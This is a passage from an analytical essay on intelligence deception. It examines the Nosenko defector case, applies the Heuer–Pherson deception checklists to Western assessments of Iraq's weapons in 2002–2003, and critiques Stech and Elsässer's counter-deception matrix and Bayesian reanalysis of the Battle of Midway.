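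The test works only if those who believe Nosenko was a false defector don't change their theory when a prediction fails. They could say that the later defectors were false too, though Heuer points out that the KGB as the West had known it for 25 years would then be little more than a front. The test is also slow, and the CIA could not reasonably keep a man confined for two decades while waiting for other defectors to settle the question.

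### Why the verdicts differed

Analysts who used different approaches looked at different evidence. The Soviet division's written standard did not mention the value of Nosenko's information, which was Solie's main reason for believing him. The division also kept its suspicions about a mole out of its formal assessments and discussed them in memoranda with limited circulation. Nosenko's defenders mostly accepted these limits, so only Jack Fieldhouse, who reviewed the case for the CIA in 1981, systematically answered the argument that had started the affair. Richard Helms, as CIA director, gave Bagley a medal for unmasking Nosenko and, about four years later, gave Solie one for rehabilitating him.

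Heuer thinks people's preferred approach depended heavily on their experience and where they worked. For example, senior counterintelligence officers knew how the KGB had used double agents to advance Felfe's career. Many of their colleagues did not know this and found the idea of a similar operation inside the CIA far-fetched.

Heuer recommends using all five approaches because each brings out evidence that the others miss. This would have required Nosenko's accusers to explain the value of his information and his defenders to address the suspected mole. But analysts would still have no rule for what to conclude when the approaches disagree, and an ACH matrix would not have settled the matter either. Under ACH's elimination rule, hundreds of anomalies would have eliminated the hypothesis that Nosenko was genuine, unless someone had first grouped those with a common cause.

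### Bagley's reply

Bagley never accepted the CIA's verdict. He sent the agency rebuttals in 1969 and 1981, and after the Cold War he talked to almost twenty intelligence veterans from the former Soviet bloc. His best argument is against the belief that the KGB would never use one of its own staff officers as a false traitor. Heuer also relied on this belief, arguing that the double agents in the Felfe case had little access to secrets and so set no precedent for using a staff officer this way.

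In May 1987, shortly before Heuer's article appeared, a KGB officer named Aleksandr Zhomov approached a CIA officer on a train in Russia and offered to explain how the KGB had caught the CIA's spies. He kept up the pretence for three years. The KGB colonel Victor Cherkashin later admitted that the purpose was to protect Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who had betrayed many of those spies. Bagley thought the KGB had used Nosenko in a very similar way. However, the KGB ended the Zhomov operation when the CIA began planning to smuggle him out of Russia. Zhomov's case therefore makes it easier to believe that Nosenko was a plant when he met the CIA in 1962, but it is much weaker evidence that the KGB would have let Nosenko defect in 1964.

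Bagley's other new evidence is weaker. Oleg Kalugin, a former head of KGB foreign counterintelligence, said that Nosenko had not served in the American department in 1960 and 1961. Yet Nosenko knew credible details of at least six cases from that period. He may have picked them up from colleagues and exaggerated his job, or the KGB may have taught them to him. One KGB veteran told Bagley that Nosenko had probably been sent, but inferred this from the circumstances. Three other veterans seemed to believe the defection was real. Bagley, who is much stricter with second-hand testimony when it favours Nosenko, dismisses their view as the product of rumours planted inside the KGB.

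The KGB may also have had more to protect than Heuer thought. In 1987 Heuer wrote that the only Soviet agents found in the CIA had been contract agents, not staff. *Moles, Defectors, and Deceptions* (Hoffman and Ostermann, 2014) reproduces a talk in which Bagley said that at least two moles from Angleton's time had since come to light. If Bagley was right, the KGB had the motive Heuer thought it lacked, but that would not show it sent Nosenko.

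On balance, Nosenko was probably a genuine defector. The main reasons to think so are that he helped close down KGB operations and that, if he was a false defector, the KGB would have had to surrender one of its own officers to the CIA indefinitely. The KGB files that might settle the question remain closed.

Bagley blamed his defeat on self-deception, which he considered the chronic weakness of intelligence services. He cited Lenin, who repeatedly dismissed warnings about Roman Malinovsky, a leading Bolshevik who turned out to be a tsarist police agent. Bagley's examples all involve justified suspicions, so they cannot show how often similar suspicions fall on loyal people. In the Nosenko affair, such suspicions damaged the careers of several innocent CIA officers. But an editor's introduction to Heuer's article acknowledges that clearing Nosenko contributed to years of reluctance to suspect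 even Ames.

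## The deception checklists and Iraq's weapons, 2002 to 2003

Four checklists turn much of Heuer's advice about suspect sources into short questions. They cover motive, opportunity and means (MOM), past opposition practices (POP), the manipulability of sources (MOSES) and the evaluation of evidence (EVE). Iraq is a hard case for these checklists because American and British agencies knew in 2002 that Saddam Hussein might deceive them, and this helped convince them that he was hiding stocks of chemical and biological weapons that he did not have.

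### The questions

The lists appear in a textbook by Heuer and Randolph Pherson, a former American intelligence analyst. *Notes on Structured Analytic Techniques for Intelligence Analysis* (2021) reproduces the questions, which in slightly shortened form are:

| List | What analysts ask |
|---|---|
| MOM | What are the potential deceiver's goals? Through what channels could it feed us information? What would it suffer if the deception came out? Would it have to sacrifice sensitive information to make a channel credible? Can it find out whether the deception is working? |
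| POP | Does the adversary have a history of deception? Do present circumstances fit the pattern? If not, are there other precedents? If not, have circumstances changed in a way that would explain deception now? |
| MOSES | Could the potential deceiver control or manipulate the source? Why do we think the source is reliable? Does the source have direct access to the information? How good is its track record? |
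| EVE | How accurate is the reporting, and has anyone checked the whole chain, including translations? Does the critical evidence check out? Does one kind of source conflict with another? Do other sources corroborate it? Is any evidence missing that we would expect to see? |

Several of these match Heuer's approaches to the Nosenko case. The question about sacrificing information is his cost accounting test, and EVE is largely a search for anomalies.

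Heuer and Pherson tell analysts to be concerned about deception when:

- the potential deceiver has a history of it;
- key information arrives at a critical time, when one side has a great deal to gain or lose;
- the source's bona fides are questionable;
- the analysis depends on a single critical report;
- accepting the information would mean changing a key assumption or judgment;
- accepting it would lead the government to spend or divert significant resources;
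- the potential deceiver may be able to learn how its target is handling the information.

Most of this is sensible, but the advice about key assumptions could do harm. It directs analysts to suspect reports that contradict their beliefs, and Heuer had warned in 1981 that these reports may be the true ones. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Operations Security and Deception* (2020) teaches its deception planners that reinforcing a belief is easier than changing one. Reports planted on that principle would match what analysts already believe, so they would seldom arouse this suspicion.

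### Where the lists come from and who uses them

The deception checklists appear to have originated in the United States. The Mind Collection's *Deception Detection* credits them to Pherson and his *Handbook of Analytic Tools and Techniques*.

British adoption of the lists is harder to establish. If they entered British training through an official document, it was probably *Quick Wins for Busy Analysts*, a 2012 Ministry of Defence guide. The College of Policing's *Intelligence management references* (2013) directs police analysts to this guide and to twelve guidance notes from Defence Intelligence and the Joint Intelligence Organisation. One of the notes is on ACH and none is on deception, although the further reading includes Pherson's handbook.

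The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) teaches ACH and a check on the quality of information, but its lexicon has no deception checklist. This third edition is apparently still current, since a Wired-Gov notice recommended the handbook in April 2026 without mentioning a newer version. Under NATO doctrine, which Britain has adopted, the chief of the intelligence staff is responsible for detecting deception, and commanders should expect it. The doctrine's passage on counter-deception includes no questions for the staff to ask.

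There is almost no public evidence that the lists have helped anyone in a live case. Heuer and Pherson write that analysts have found some accompanying rules helpful, such as not relying on a single source and looking for material evidence to support what people say, but this only reports users' impressions. The Mind Collection's worked example is the film *Interstellar*, in which a stranded astronaut fakes data about his planet so that someone will rescue him. The lists pointed to deception, but the writer already knew the astronaut was lying.

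### What each list can contribute

MOM and POP help analysts judge how likely deception is before they examine the reports, and so help set the starting odds in Bayes' rule. MOSES and EVE help them judge whether deception is happening now, and supply the likelihood ratios.

Suppose analysts put the chance that one government is deceiving them at 70%, because it has a strong motive and a long record of deception, and the chance for another government at 5%. They then find the same flaw in a key source on each country, and think such a flaw is four times as likely if the source is part of a deception as if it is not. The probability of deception rises to about 90% for the first government and 17% for the second. MOM and POP can therefore matter more than anything analysts learn about the source, which is a reason to use both checklists carefully.

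Heuer and Pherson suggest combining the checklists with ACH by adding a deception hypothesis to the matrix and entering the checklist answers as evidence. This makes it easy to count one fact several times. A government that lied to inspectors for years has shown a motive, a channel and a past practice of deception, and an analyst could enter these as three separate points against its honesty even though they all rest on the same episode.

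A separate deception exercise may also come too late. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008) says that analysts too often consider denial and deception separately from their checks on the source, the information and its relevance. The agency wanted analysts to make all these checks when they first go through the information, before they form a bias for or against the source.

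### Iraq's motive and record

This section applies the lists to Iraq in hindsight. No public record shows that either government worked through them in 2002, and the important questions are much easier to pick out once the answer is known. The section relies on information that someone in the American, British or allied governments had before the war, except where it cites later findings.

Saddam had good reasons to hide weapons. UN sanctions would remain until inspectors were satisfied that he had disarmed, and he still feared Iran, which Iraq had fought from 1980 to 1988. He also had the means, because his officials could control access to sites and intimidate scientists. His intelligence service had spied on the inspectors in the 1990s, which gave him feedback. He would not have had to give away real secrets, as the KGB would have to make a false defector credible. Only the checklist question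 about risk gave grounds to doubt that he was hiding weapons. By late 2002, if inspectors had caught him with weapons, the result would probably have been an invasion, so he had a strong reason not to have any.

On the POP list, Iraq looked even more suspect. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors uncovered a nuclear weapons programme far more advanced than Western agencies had realised. Iraq denied until July 1995 that it had ever had an offensive biological weapons programme. It admitted filling bombs and missile warheads with biological agents only after Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan that August.

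But Iraq had no stockpiles. The Iraq Survey Group, which the United States and its allies sent to find them, concluded in 2004 that Iraq had secretly destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. The group found a small number of old chemical munitions but no credible sign that Iraq had resumed production. It also concluded that Saddam had wanted to escape sanctions while keeping Iran unsure whether he was still armed.

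The first two lists were therefore a better guide to Saddam's willingness to deceive than to what weapons he had. A government may obstruct inspectors because it has weapons, because it wants a neighbour to think it has them, or because it is protecting other secrets, such as the leader's movements. Past deception makes each of these explanations more likely. An analyst who asks only whether Iraq would deceive will answer yes and may think this settles whether it has weapons.

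The wording of POP makes the mistake easier. If the present case does not fit the old pattern, the analyst must look for other precedents, and then for changed circumstances that would explain deception now. POP has no matching question about why an adversary that used to cheat might have stopped. Iraq had possible reasons to stop, including years of sanctions, intrusive inspections until 1998 and the bombing that followed them.

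### How missing weapons became evidence of hiding

In October 2002 American agencies stated with high confidence in a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment for policymakers, that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. They judged that they were seeing only part of Iraq's weapons efforts because Iraq was so good at denial and deception. In March 2002 the Joint Intelligence Committee, which prepares assessments for British ministers, had called the intelligence "sporadic and patchy" and noted that Iraq was practised at deception.

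In 2005, a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb found that American analysts had in effect reversed the burden of proof. They assumed that Iraq had kept its weapons and looked for evidence that it had not. When they found little sign of weapons, they attributed this to Iraqi concealment.

Good concealment makes a failed search less informative, but it cannot turn the failure into evidence that the weapons exist. Suppose inspectors visit a suspected site. If Iraq has no weapons, they are certain to find none. If it has weapons and hides them well, there is an 80% chance that they will find none. The likelihood ratio for weapons against no weapons is then 0.8, so finding nothing slightly reduces the probability that Iraq has weapons. If Iraq hides them perfectly, the ratio reaches its maximum of 1 and the failed search leaves the probability unchanged.

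Small reductions in confidence also add up. An analyst who starts out 90% sure that Iraq has weapons should be about 88% sure after one empty site and 49% sure after ten, if the searches are independent. The searches may not be independent, because Iraq might have learned the inspectors' targets in advance or kept everything in one place that nobody had thought of. But an analyst who relies on either explanation has to argue for it, and can check the first by looking for evidence of leaks.

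This mattered most in the last months before the war. UN inspectors returned in November 2002 and had carried out more than 700 inspections at about 400 sites by March 2003, without finding the stockpiles. *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), the report of the British inquiry led by Lord Butler, recorded surprise that neither officials nor the agencies had re-evaluated the intelligence as these results came in.

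Gaps in Iraq's records were another kind of missing evidence, and they did count against it. In January 2003 Hans Blix, the chief inspector, told the UN Security Council that an Iraqi air force document suggested Iraq had used about 6,500 fewer chemical bombs in the 1980s than it had declared. Iraq could not properly account for the difference. A government that had destroyed its weapons should have been better able to prove it, so the missing records made concealment more likely. However, Iraq had carried out much of the destruction in secret and without adequate records, so even an honest account in 2003 would have had gaps.

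Analysts also misread signs of compliance. In February 2003 Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, told the Security Council about an intercepted order to remove the words "nerve agents" from Iraqi wireless instructions, which he presented as concealment. Kevin Woods, James Lacey and Williamson Murray, who studied captured Iraqi documents and interviewed officials, argued in *Saddam's Delusions* (2006) that by then the regime was trying to remove anything that could suggest a violation. The army could have sent that order either to hide nerve agents or to clear out old paperwork. Concealment seemed the obvious explanation because of Iraq's record, and few people looked for another.

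### What questions about sources and evidence would have raised

Much of the American case on biological weapons came from an Iraqi chemical engineer, code-named Curveball, who had sought asylum in Germany. He described mobile laboratories for producing biological agents. German intelligence passed on his claims but did not let the CIA question him, and the Defense Intelligence Agency circulated about a hundred reports based on his account. Under MOSES, an analyst would have had to write that he had no track record and that the Americans had little basis for judging him reliable. In 2011 he told *The Guardian* that he had made the story up to help bring down Saddam.

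MOM would also have been useful if analysts had applied it to Curveball instead of Saddam, because an asylum seeker has an obvious reason to make himself valuable to his hosts. But the POP list is named for an "opposition", which in 2002 meant the Iraqi government, and Curveball was not working for it. In Stech and Elsässer's terms, his deception was local. An agency looking only for an Iraqi government plot would have had no reason to suspect a man whose story damaged Iraq.

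EVE would have turned up a problem with the corroboration. Another source, introduced by an exile group that wanted Saddam overthrown, also described mobile laboratories. The Defense Intelligence Agency warned in May 2002 that this source was a fabricator, but did not withdraw his original report. The estimate cited the report that October, and Powell used it in his speech. Someone who checked the critical evidence with the agency that had issued the report could have found the problem in 2002.

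Other items would have failed similar checks:

- **The 45-minute claim.** A British government dossier of September 2002 stated that Iraq could deploy some chemical or biological weapons within 45 minutes of an order. According to the Butler Review, the claim had reached British intelligence third-hand, from an Iraqi military source through two other people. Heuer and Pherson warn analysts that a sub-source, the person from whom a source gets information, can matter more than the source.

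- **Tanker trucks.** American analysts believed that Iraq was moving chemical weapons, partly because satellite images showed more and more of a certain type of truck at suspect sites. The Silberman-Robb commission found that the United States had also been taking more images, which could account for some of the apparent increase. The Defense Intelligence Agency now tells analysts to ask whether the frequency of collection has recently changed.

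- **Aluminium tubes.** Most American agencies thought Iraq had ordered high-strength tubes for centrifuges to enrich uranium. The Energy Department's specialists, who knew most about centrifuges, thought the tubes were probably for ordinary artillery rockets, and they were right.

- **Hussein Kamel.** The defection that exposed Iraq's biological weapons did a great deal to convince Western governments that Saddam was a habitual liar. Kamel also told UN inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its weapons. He could have been wrong or lying, but analysts who relied on part of his account needed a reason to discount the rest.

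The Butler Review found that by 2004 the Secret Intelligence Service had withdrawn the reports of one of its main human sources and doubted an important sub-source of another. Two main sources still seemed reliable, and their reports had been less worrying than the others. Comparing the sources' access and track records might have revealed some of this earlier, but the service would have had to share more of its reporting. In September 2002 it withheld one important report from the Defence Intelligence experts best placed to judge it.

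The lists might not have worked even if analysts had used them. Curveball had said that trucks carrying the laboratories passed through a particular site, but satellite images showed a wall across their path. American analysts noticed the conflict and suggested that the wall might be temporary, put up to deceive them. They had asked one of EVE's questions, then used the deception hypothesis to dismiss the answer. A checklist prompts an analyst to look for such conflicts, but it has no rule for how many the analyst may explain as deception before doubting the source.

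The question the agencies were trying to answer made this worse. The Defense Intelligence Agency's primer gives "Where is the WMD in Iraq?" as an example of a badly framed issue, because it assumes that Iraq has WMD. Someone working on that question will treat an empty site as a reason to search somewhere else.

### Jervis's argument

The political scientist Robert Jervis thought the official inquiries had made the failure look too easy to avoid. In *Reports, Politics, and Intelligence Failures* (2006), he agreed that the analysis had serious faults. Analysts had not considered enough alternatives, had given too little weight to negative evidence and had not made clear how far their conclusions rested on what seemed plausible. But he argued that correcting these faults would only have made analysts less certain, and that they should still have judged that Iraq probably had active weapons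 programmes.

Jervis's main reason was Saddam's behaviour. Saddam had used chemical weapons against Iran and against Iraqi Kurds, had hidden his programmes for years, and had accepted enormous losses from sanctions that full cooperation might have ended. Hidden weapons explained this well. The explanation that proved closer to the truth, that he had disarmed but would not fully prove it, would have seemed far-fetched to most people in 2002. Jervis thought an analyst who proposed it would have had little specific evidence. He also criticised inferring bad reasoning from a bad result, since careful people working from misleading evidence will sometimes be wrong.

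The four lists support his argument up to a point. MOM and POP give a high starting probability. Most of what MOSES and EVE reveal weakens the evidence for weapons but is not evidence that Iraq had none. If Curveball is a liar, analysts lose his reports and return roughly to their earlier beliefs. On the scale British defence analysts now use, the right judgment in October 2002 might have been "likely" (about 55% to 75%) instead of "almost certain" (95% or more).

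The UK Ministry of Defence is more optimistic. In its handbook, it cites the finding of the Chilcot Inquiry, Britain's later investigation of the war, that officials had presented the intelligence with unjustified certainty. It argues that red teaming, a set of techniques for challenging a group's assumptions, could have produced a sounder analysis and so a better outcome. It is probably right about the analysis, but the claim about the outcome needs an explanation of how a less certain estimate would have changed the decision, and Jervis doubted that such an estimate would have stopped the war.

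Jervis is most persuasive about chemical and biological weapons in the autumn of 2002, when the inspectors had been away for almost four years. His case is weaker on nuclear weapons. The State Department's intelligence bureau looked at much the same evidence in 2002 and did not find a compelling case that Iraq had restarted its programme, so better reasoning could lead to a different conclusion and not merely a more cautious one. His case is also weaker for March 2003, after months of inspections. An analyst who had been 70% sure in October and then took the empty sites seriously could reasonably have fallen below 50%.

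Lower confidence would still have been useful. A minister who hears that Iraq probably, rather than certainly, has weapons, and that the best evidence comes from a man the CIA has not met, has a reason to ask for more time or another source.

### What Britain changed after the Butler Review

The Butler Review found that over-reaction to earlier mistakes had influenced British assessments. Having underestimated Iraq in 1991, analysts were inclined to assume the worst, and their estimates lost caveats as they came into general use. The review recommended stronger checks on human sources and asked the government to consider creating an analysis specialism with its own career structure across the agencies.

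The government created a Professional Head of Intelligence Analysis in the Cabinet Office to oversee analysts' training, methods and careers. The Secret Intelligence Service appointed a senior officer to oversee the quality of its reporting. King's College London began a course for analysts from across the intelligence agencies, which Michael Goodman and David Omand described in *What Analysts Need to Understand* (2008). It covered the history of intelligence, its failures and its relations with policymakers, so it was meant to improve analysts' judgment more broadly than training in techniques would.

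The office, now called the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, also sets common standards. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Intelligence, Counter-intelligence and Security Support to Joint Operations* (2023), all-source analysts in defence must make their work auditable, rigorous and independent, among other requirements. Every intelligence product must state probabilities in words with fixed numerical ranges, which addresses the problem Heuer saw in "probably". Kristian Gustafson argues in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military* that this helps stop commanders hearing more certainty than analysts intended.

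The same doctrine covers much of MOSES and EVE without using those names. Analysts must grade a source's reliability, from A to F, separately from the credibility of each report, from 1 to 6, because a reliable source can make an honest mistake or come under hostile control. The UK Ministry of Defence warns them about circular reporting, in which one claim returns by several routes and so seems to be corroborated. It also tells them not to discard a report simply because it contradicts the others. Under these rules, a third-hand claim like the one about 45 minutes could still receive a B for reliability if the analyst graded only the man who passed it on and not the people he got it from.

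## Midway: a lost battle reanalysed with a modified matrix

Western agencies expected Iraq to deceive them and explained away evidence that it wasn't doing so. Japanese planners made a different mistake before the Battle of Midway when they failed to connect the signs of a real deception. In 2004, Stech and Elsässer, researchers at the MITRE Corporation, asked whether the planners could have detected it with a modified version of Heuer's matrix.

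In June 1942 Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, commander of Japan's Combined Fleet, sent four aircraft carriers to attack Midway, a small American base northwest of Hawaii. His main purpose was to draw out and destroy the American carriers, which the attack on Pearl Harbor had missed. According to *The Role of COMINT in the Battle of Midway*, a history of the codebreaking, he reasoned that the American fleet would have to come out and fight because the Americans could not let Midway fall. But American codebreakers had been reading parts of the Japanese navy's main code since March, and Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet, had three carriers waiting near the island. On 4 June their dive-bombers sank three of the Japanese carriers within minutes and the fourth later.

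The Americans had helped hide the ambush with false radio traffic, which Frederick Parker describes in a volume of the National Security Agency's *United States Cryptologic History*. On 24 May General Douglas MacArthur proposed making the Japanese think that a carrier force was still in the Coral Sea, northeast of Australia. A seaplane tender, the *Tangier*, and a cruiser, the *Salt Lake City*, sailed around the area exchanging messages like those carriers send. Japanese radio analysts heard them and told Yamamoto, who was already on his way to Midway, that American carriers were still in the south. The story was plausible because Japanese aircraft had sighted the carriers *Enterprise* and *Hornet* near the Solomon Islands on 15 and 16 May, just as Nimitz was ordering them back to Hawaii.

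### Three hypotheses and eighteen items of evidence

Stech and Elsässer take three hypotheses from the records of Japanese planning:

- **H1:** The invasion will surprise the Americans, who will then send their carriers to try to retake Midway.
- **H2:** The invasion will surprise the Americans, and they will not respond.
- **H3:** The Americans know about the attack, and their carriers will be waiting near Midway.

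Yamamoto's plan depended on H1. In early April, Japanese war-gamers assumed that the Americans would keep to Japan's timetable, and did not play out the other two possibilities. During games in early May, someone warned that American carriers might appear on the strike force's flank while its aircraft were attacking Midway, but the umpire's rulings prevented effective planning for this. On 24 May Yamamoto's chief of staff, Matome Ugaki, said that nobody knew where two American carriers were, and that they might be near Australia or Hawaii. The planners had thought of all three hypotheses, but they considered them one at a time and never compared them against all the evidence.

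The paper makes that comparison twice, first with ACH and then with a modified version, ACH-CD (CD for counter-deception). The ratings for H1 and H3 are almost the same in both, so the table lists them once. A plus means an item favours the hypothesis, a minus means it counts against it, and a question mark means its bearing is uncertain.

| Evidence | H1 | H2 in ACH | H2 in ACH-CD | H3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
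| American carrier raids expose weak Japanese reconnaissance, January to March | − | + | − | + |
| American carriers surprise Japanese landing forces off New Guinea, March | − | − | − | + |
| British forces surprise the Japanese carriers in the Indian Ocean, April | − | + | − | + |
| Japanese radio analysis correctly points to the Doolittle air raid on Japan, April | + | + | + | − |
| American ships occupy French Frigate Shoals | − | ? | + | + |
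| Radio intelligence detects American carriers in the Coral Sea, early May | + | − | + | − |
| Naval staff assumes that only two American carriers are left | + | + | + | − |
| Aircraft sight two carriers near the Solomons, 15–16 May | + | ? | + | − |
| Radio traffic places two carriers in the South Pacific, up to 3 June | + | ? | + | − |
| Midway reports a water shortage | + | − | + | ? |
| No long-range reconnaissance aircraft survives a mission to Midway in May | − | ? | − | + |
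| Fleet estimate puts two carriers near Australia or Hawaii | + | + | + | − |
| Japanese intelligence on the Aleutian Islands is poor | + (? in ACH-CD) | + | ? | + (? in ACH-CD) |
| Signs of American readiness, late May | − | − | − | + |
| Naval staff suspects that the Americans have discovered the plan, 2 June | − | − | − | + |
| Strike force estimates that no enemy carriers are nearby, 3 June | + | + | + | − |
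| American aircraft find the invasion force, 3 June | − | ? | − | + |
| A Japanese scout plane sights the American carriers, 4 June | − | − | − | + |

### The charge against plain ACH

Stech and Elsässer worry that ACH can make analysts easier to deceive. As they describe it, analysts using the method judge how likely each hypothesis is given the evidence, but are not told to consider how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were false.

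In the paper's krypton example, an analyst takes the gas as a sure sign of a nuclear weapons programme and overlooks its use in testing pipelines. The likelihood ratio is only 1.5, so an analyst who first put the chance of a programme at 10% should raise it to about 14%. The paper adds that a country without a programme might release krypton on purpose, as a cheap way to deter its neighbours. If that possibility raised the chance of detecting krypton without enrichment from 60% to 80%, the ratio would fall to about 1.1 and detecting the gas would be almost no evidence of a programme.

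The same arithmetic explains deception in general. False signs make the evidence more likely when the hypothesis is false, and denial makes it less likely when the hypothesis is true. Both push the likelihood ratio towards 1, and an analyst who never estimates how likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is false will miss this shift.

ACH-CD therefore makes two changes. Analysts must include courses of action that involve denial or deception among their hypotheses. For every pairing of evidence and hypothesis, they must also estimate the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true and its probability if the hypothesis is false. Eighteen items of evidence and three hypotheses would require 108 estimates, and Stech and Elsässer call making these estimates the most time-consuming step.

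They also wrote software that generates an adversary's possible plans and works out which observations would best distinguish them. It sorts observations into those a deceiver must hide, those a deceiver might fake and those that make no difference. Some of the most useful observations are of something missing, which people find particularly hard to reason about. The list could help an analyst decide where to look, or an enemy planner decide what to hide.

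The charge against ACH is only partly fair. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* tells analysts to make all the reasonable alternatives compete, and Heuer has them rate each item of evidence against every hypothesis before moving on to the next item. An analyst who had listed "the country is testing pipelines" would have given krypton a plus there too, and would have seen that it was not diagnostic. If the list of hypotheses is complete, the probability of the evidence when H1 is false is an average of its probabilities under the other hypotheses, weighted by how likely each of them is. Heuer also recommended including deception as a hypothesis. ACH-CD's real improvement is its use of numbers, since a plus can mean either 90% or 60%.

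The false radio traffic shows how much the second probability can matter. Suppose Japanese analysts thought they would hear carriers in the South Pacific 90% of the time if the Americans suspected nothing, but only 10% of the time if the carriers were at Midway and nobody was faking their signals. The traffic would count against an ambush by a ratio of 9. But a fleet planning an ambush has good reason to fake its signals. If the analysts gave faking an even chance, and expected to hear fake signals as often as real ones (90% of the time), the traffic would be 50% likely under H3. The ratio against an ambush would fall from 9 to 1.8.

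### Local and global deception at Midway

Stech and Elsässer also apply their distinction between local and global deception to denial. A satellite may fail to photograph a ship because of fog, which is local denial, or because the enemy has laid smoke as part of a plan, which is global denial. To tell them apart, analysts list the events that a coordinated plan would cause and estimate how likely each observation would be with and without those events.

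Before Midway, several Japanese attempts to reconnoitre American forces failed. None of the long-range aircraft sent to Midway in May survived. The Japanese navy also planned a seaplane flight over Pearl Harbor, with a submarine refuelling the aircraft at French Frigate Shoals, a reef about 500 miles west of Oahu. The submarine's captain found an American ship anchored in the lagoon, and it was still there when he returned two days later, so the navy cancelled the flight. Nimitz had ordered patrols of the reef on 13 May because his codebreakers had warned him of the flight. Each failure could have looked like bad luck on its own, but an analyst who considered them together would have had reason to suspect that the Americans were deliberately blocking reconnaissance.

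The paper's list of signs of American deception is less careful. It includes apparent American carrier losses in the Battle of the Coral Sea in early May. The Japanese believed they had sunk both the *Lexington* and the *Yorktown* there, but the *Yorktown* survived and fought at Midway. The Japanese had misjudged the results of a battle, which in the paper's own terms is a local error.

Other entries would make a deception hypothesis very hard to disprove, because an analyst could treat radio traffic from either the South Pacific or near Hawaii as evidence of deception. On this list, carrier radio traffic in the South Pacific is a sign that the Americans were imitating carriers, and radio traffic near Hawaii is a sign of a "double play", in which a deceiver hints at the truth so that the target will reject it.

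The list also treats the failure to detect carriers near Hawaii or Midway as a sign that the Americans were hiding them. This repeats the mistake analysts made about Iraq's empty weapons sites, since finding no carriers could not make an ambush more likely. The lack of sightings in the South Pacific was better evidence. Japanese radio operators could still hear two carriers there, but after mid-May nobody saw them. If Japanese aircraft were searching those waters regularly, they should have found real carriers.

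### What the counts favour

In the paper, plain ACH gives nine items for H1 and nine against, seven for H2 and six against, and ten for H3 and seven against. ACH-CD gives eight for H1 and nine against, nine for H2 and eight against, and nine for H3 and seven against. Stech and Elsässer conclude only that the evidence did not strongly favour H1, and that the planners therefore had good reason to re-examine a plan that depended on it.

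The reanalysis does not apply Heuer's rule of choosing the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. In the plain matrix, that rule selects H2, which is wrong. Relying on H2 would also have been dangerous, because it implies that no American carriers would come.

ACH-CD gives the right answer, but partly because of the last item, the sighting of American carriers on 4 June. By then the ambush was already under way, so the Japanese no longer needed to predict where the carriers were, and their own carriers were about two hours from destruction. The next table shows how the number of items against each hypothesis changes when this item and a few others are treated differently. Only the two full counts come from the paper.

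| Version of the matrix | Against H1 | Against H2 | Against H3 | Fewest against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACH, all 18 items | 9 | 6 | 7 | H2 |
| ACH without the 4 June sighting | 8 | 5 | 7 | H2 |
| ACH-CD, all 18 items | 9 | 8 | 7 | H3 |
| ACH-CD without the 4 June sighting | 8 | 7 | 7 | H2 and H3 tie |
| The same, with the false radio traffic rated "?" for H3 | 8 | 7 | 6 | H3 |
| ACH-CD without the 4 June sighting or the two items on weak Japanese reconnaissance | 6 | 5 | 7 | H2 |

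The change in the fifth row is reasonable. The false radio traffic still has a minus under H3 in the ACH-CD matrix, so the American deception counts against the hypothesis it was meant to hide. A question mark would better follow the paper's own advice and would break the tie in favour of H3.

But the case for the change in the last row is equally good. The American carrier raids of January to March and the surprise in the Indian Ocean showed that Japanese reconnaissance was poor. It would have been just as poor whatever the Americans intended to do in June, so these two items do little to distinguish between the hypotheses. They give more reason to worry about missing an ambush than to expect one. Dropping them puts H2 ahead again.

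Apart from the item on the Aleutians, the two full matrices also differ only in the H2 column. Asking how likely the evidence would be if each hypothesis were false did not change the comparison between H1 and H3, which have nine and seven items against them respectively. ACH-CD does better than ACH on this case because its authors rated H2 more harshly the second time.

### From 9% to 98%

The paper's most striking result comes from a Bayesian network, which can give some items of evidence more weight than others. Stech and Elsässer started with probabilities of 70% for H1, 20% for H2, 9% for H3 and 1% for anything else. H3 rose to over 85% when they entered only the signs of denial and deception, and to 98% when they entered all the evidence.

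They also calculated how the probabilities would have changed over time:

| | Starting point | April | May | 3 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1: surprised, then responds | 70% | 69% | 29% | under 2% |
| H2: surprised, no response | 20% | 20% | 1% | under 1% |
| H3: waiting near Midway | 9% | 10% | 70% | 98% |

The network's result therefore does not depend on the sighting on 4 June. If its figures for May are right, the Japanese had a strong warning at about the time the strike force left home.

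Raising the probability of H3 from 9% to 98% means raising its odds from 9:91 to 98:2, which takes a combined likelihood ratio of about 500. Nine independent items, each twice as likely if H3 is true as if it is false, would be enough, since doubling nine times gives 512. The ACH-CD matrix has nine items for H3 but also seven against it. If each of those seven halved the odds, the combined ratio would be only 4 and the probability of H3 would end at 28%.

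Most of the rise must therefore come from the weights. Stech and Elsässer say that the probabilities linking the evidence to the hypotheses represent what a counter-deception analyst would expect, but they include no table of them. They also chose them knowing how the battle ended, and someone who knows about the ambush will find it very hard to judge how alarming a few missing aircraft would have seemed in May 1942. The result is sensitive to such judgments. If every likelihood ratio in the network were replaced by its square root, so that a ratio of 4 became 2, H3 would finish at 69% instead of 98%.

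A Japanese commander who saw even a 28% chance that enemy carriers were waiting nearby would have had good reason to search more widely before sending his aircraft to bomb Midway. The paper's broad claim, that the evidence justified taking an ambush seriously, is therefore much easier to defend than its figure of 98%.

The strike force's commanders would still have needed to receive the evidence. According to *United States Cryptologic History*, Japanese analysts noticed that 72 of 180 messages from Pearl Harbor were urgent, which suggested that an American task force was at sea. Wake Island reported American patrol planes far from Midway. On 30 May an American submarine just ahead of the Japanese transports sent a long urgent message, a sign that it had found them. Yamamoto passed none of this to the carriers, either because he assumed they had heard it from Tokyo or because he would not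 break radio silence.

The matrix combines what the naval staff suspected on 2 June with what the strike force believed on 3 June, as though one analyst had access to both. ACH-CD might have helped the staff in Tokyo or on Yamamoto's flagship, but Vice Admiral Chuichi Nagumo, who commanded the carriers, could not have used it to weigh reports he never received.

### Incongruities, several channels and experiments

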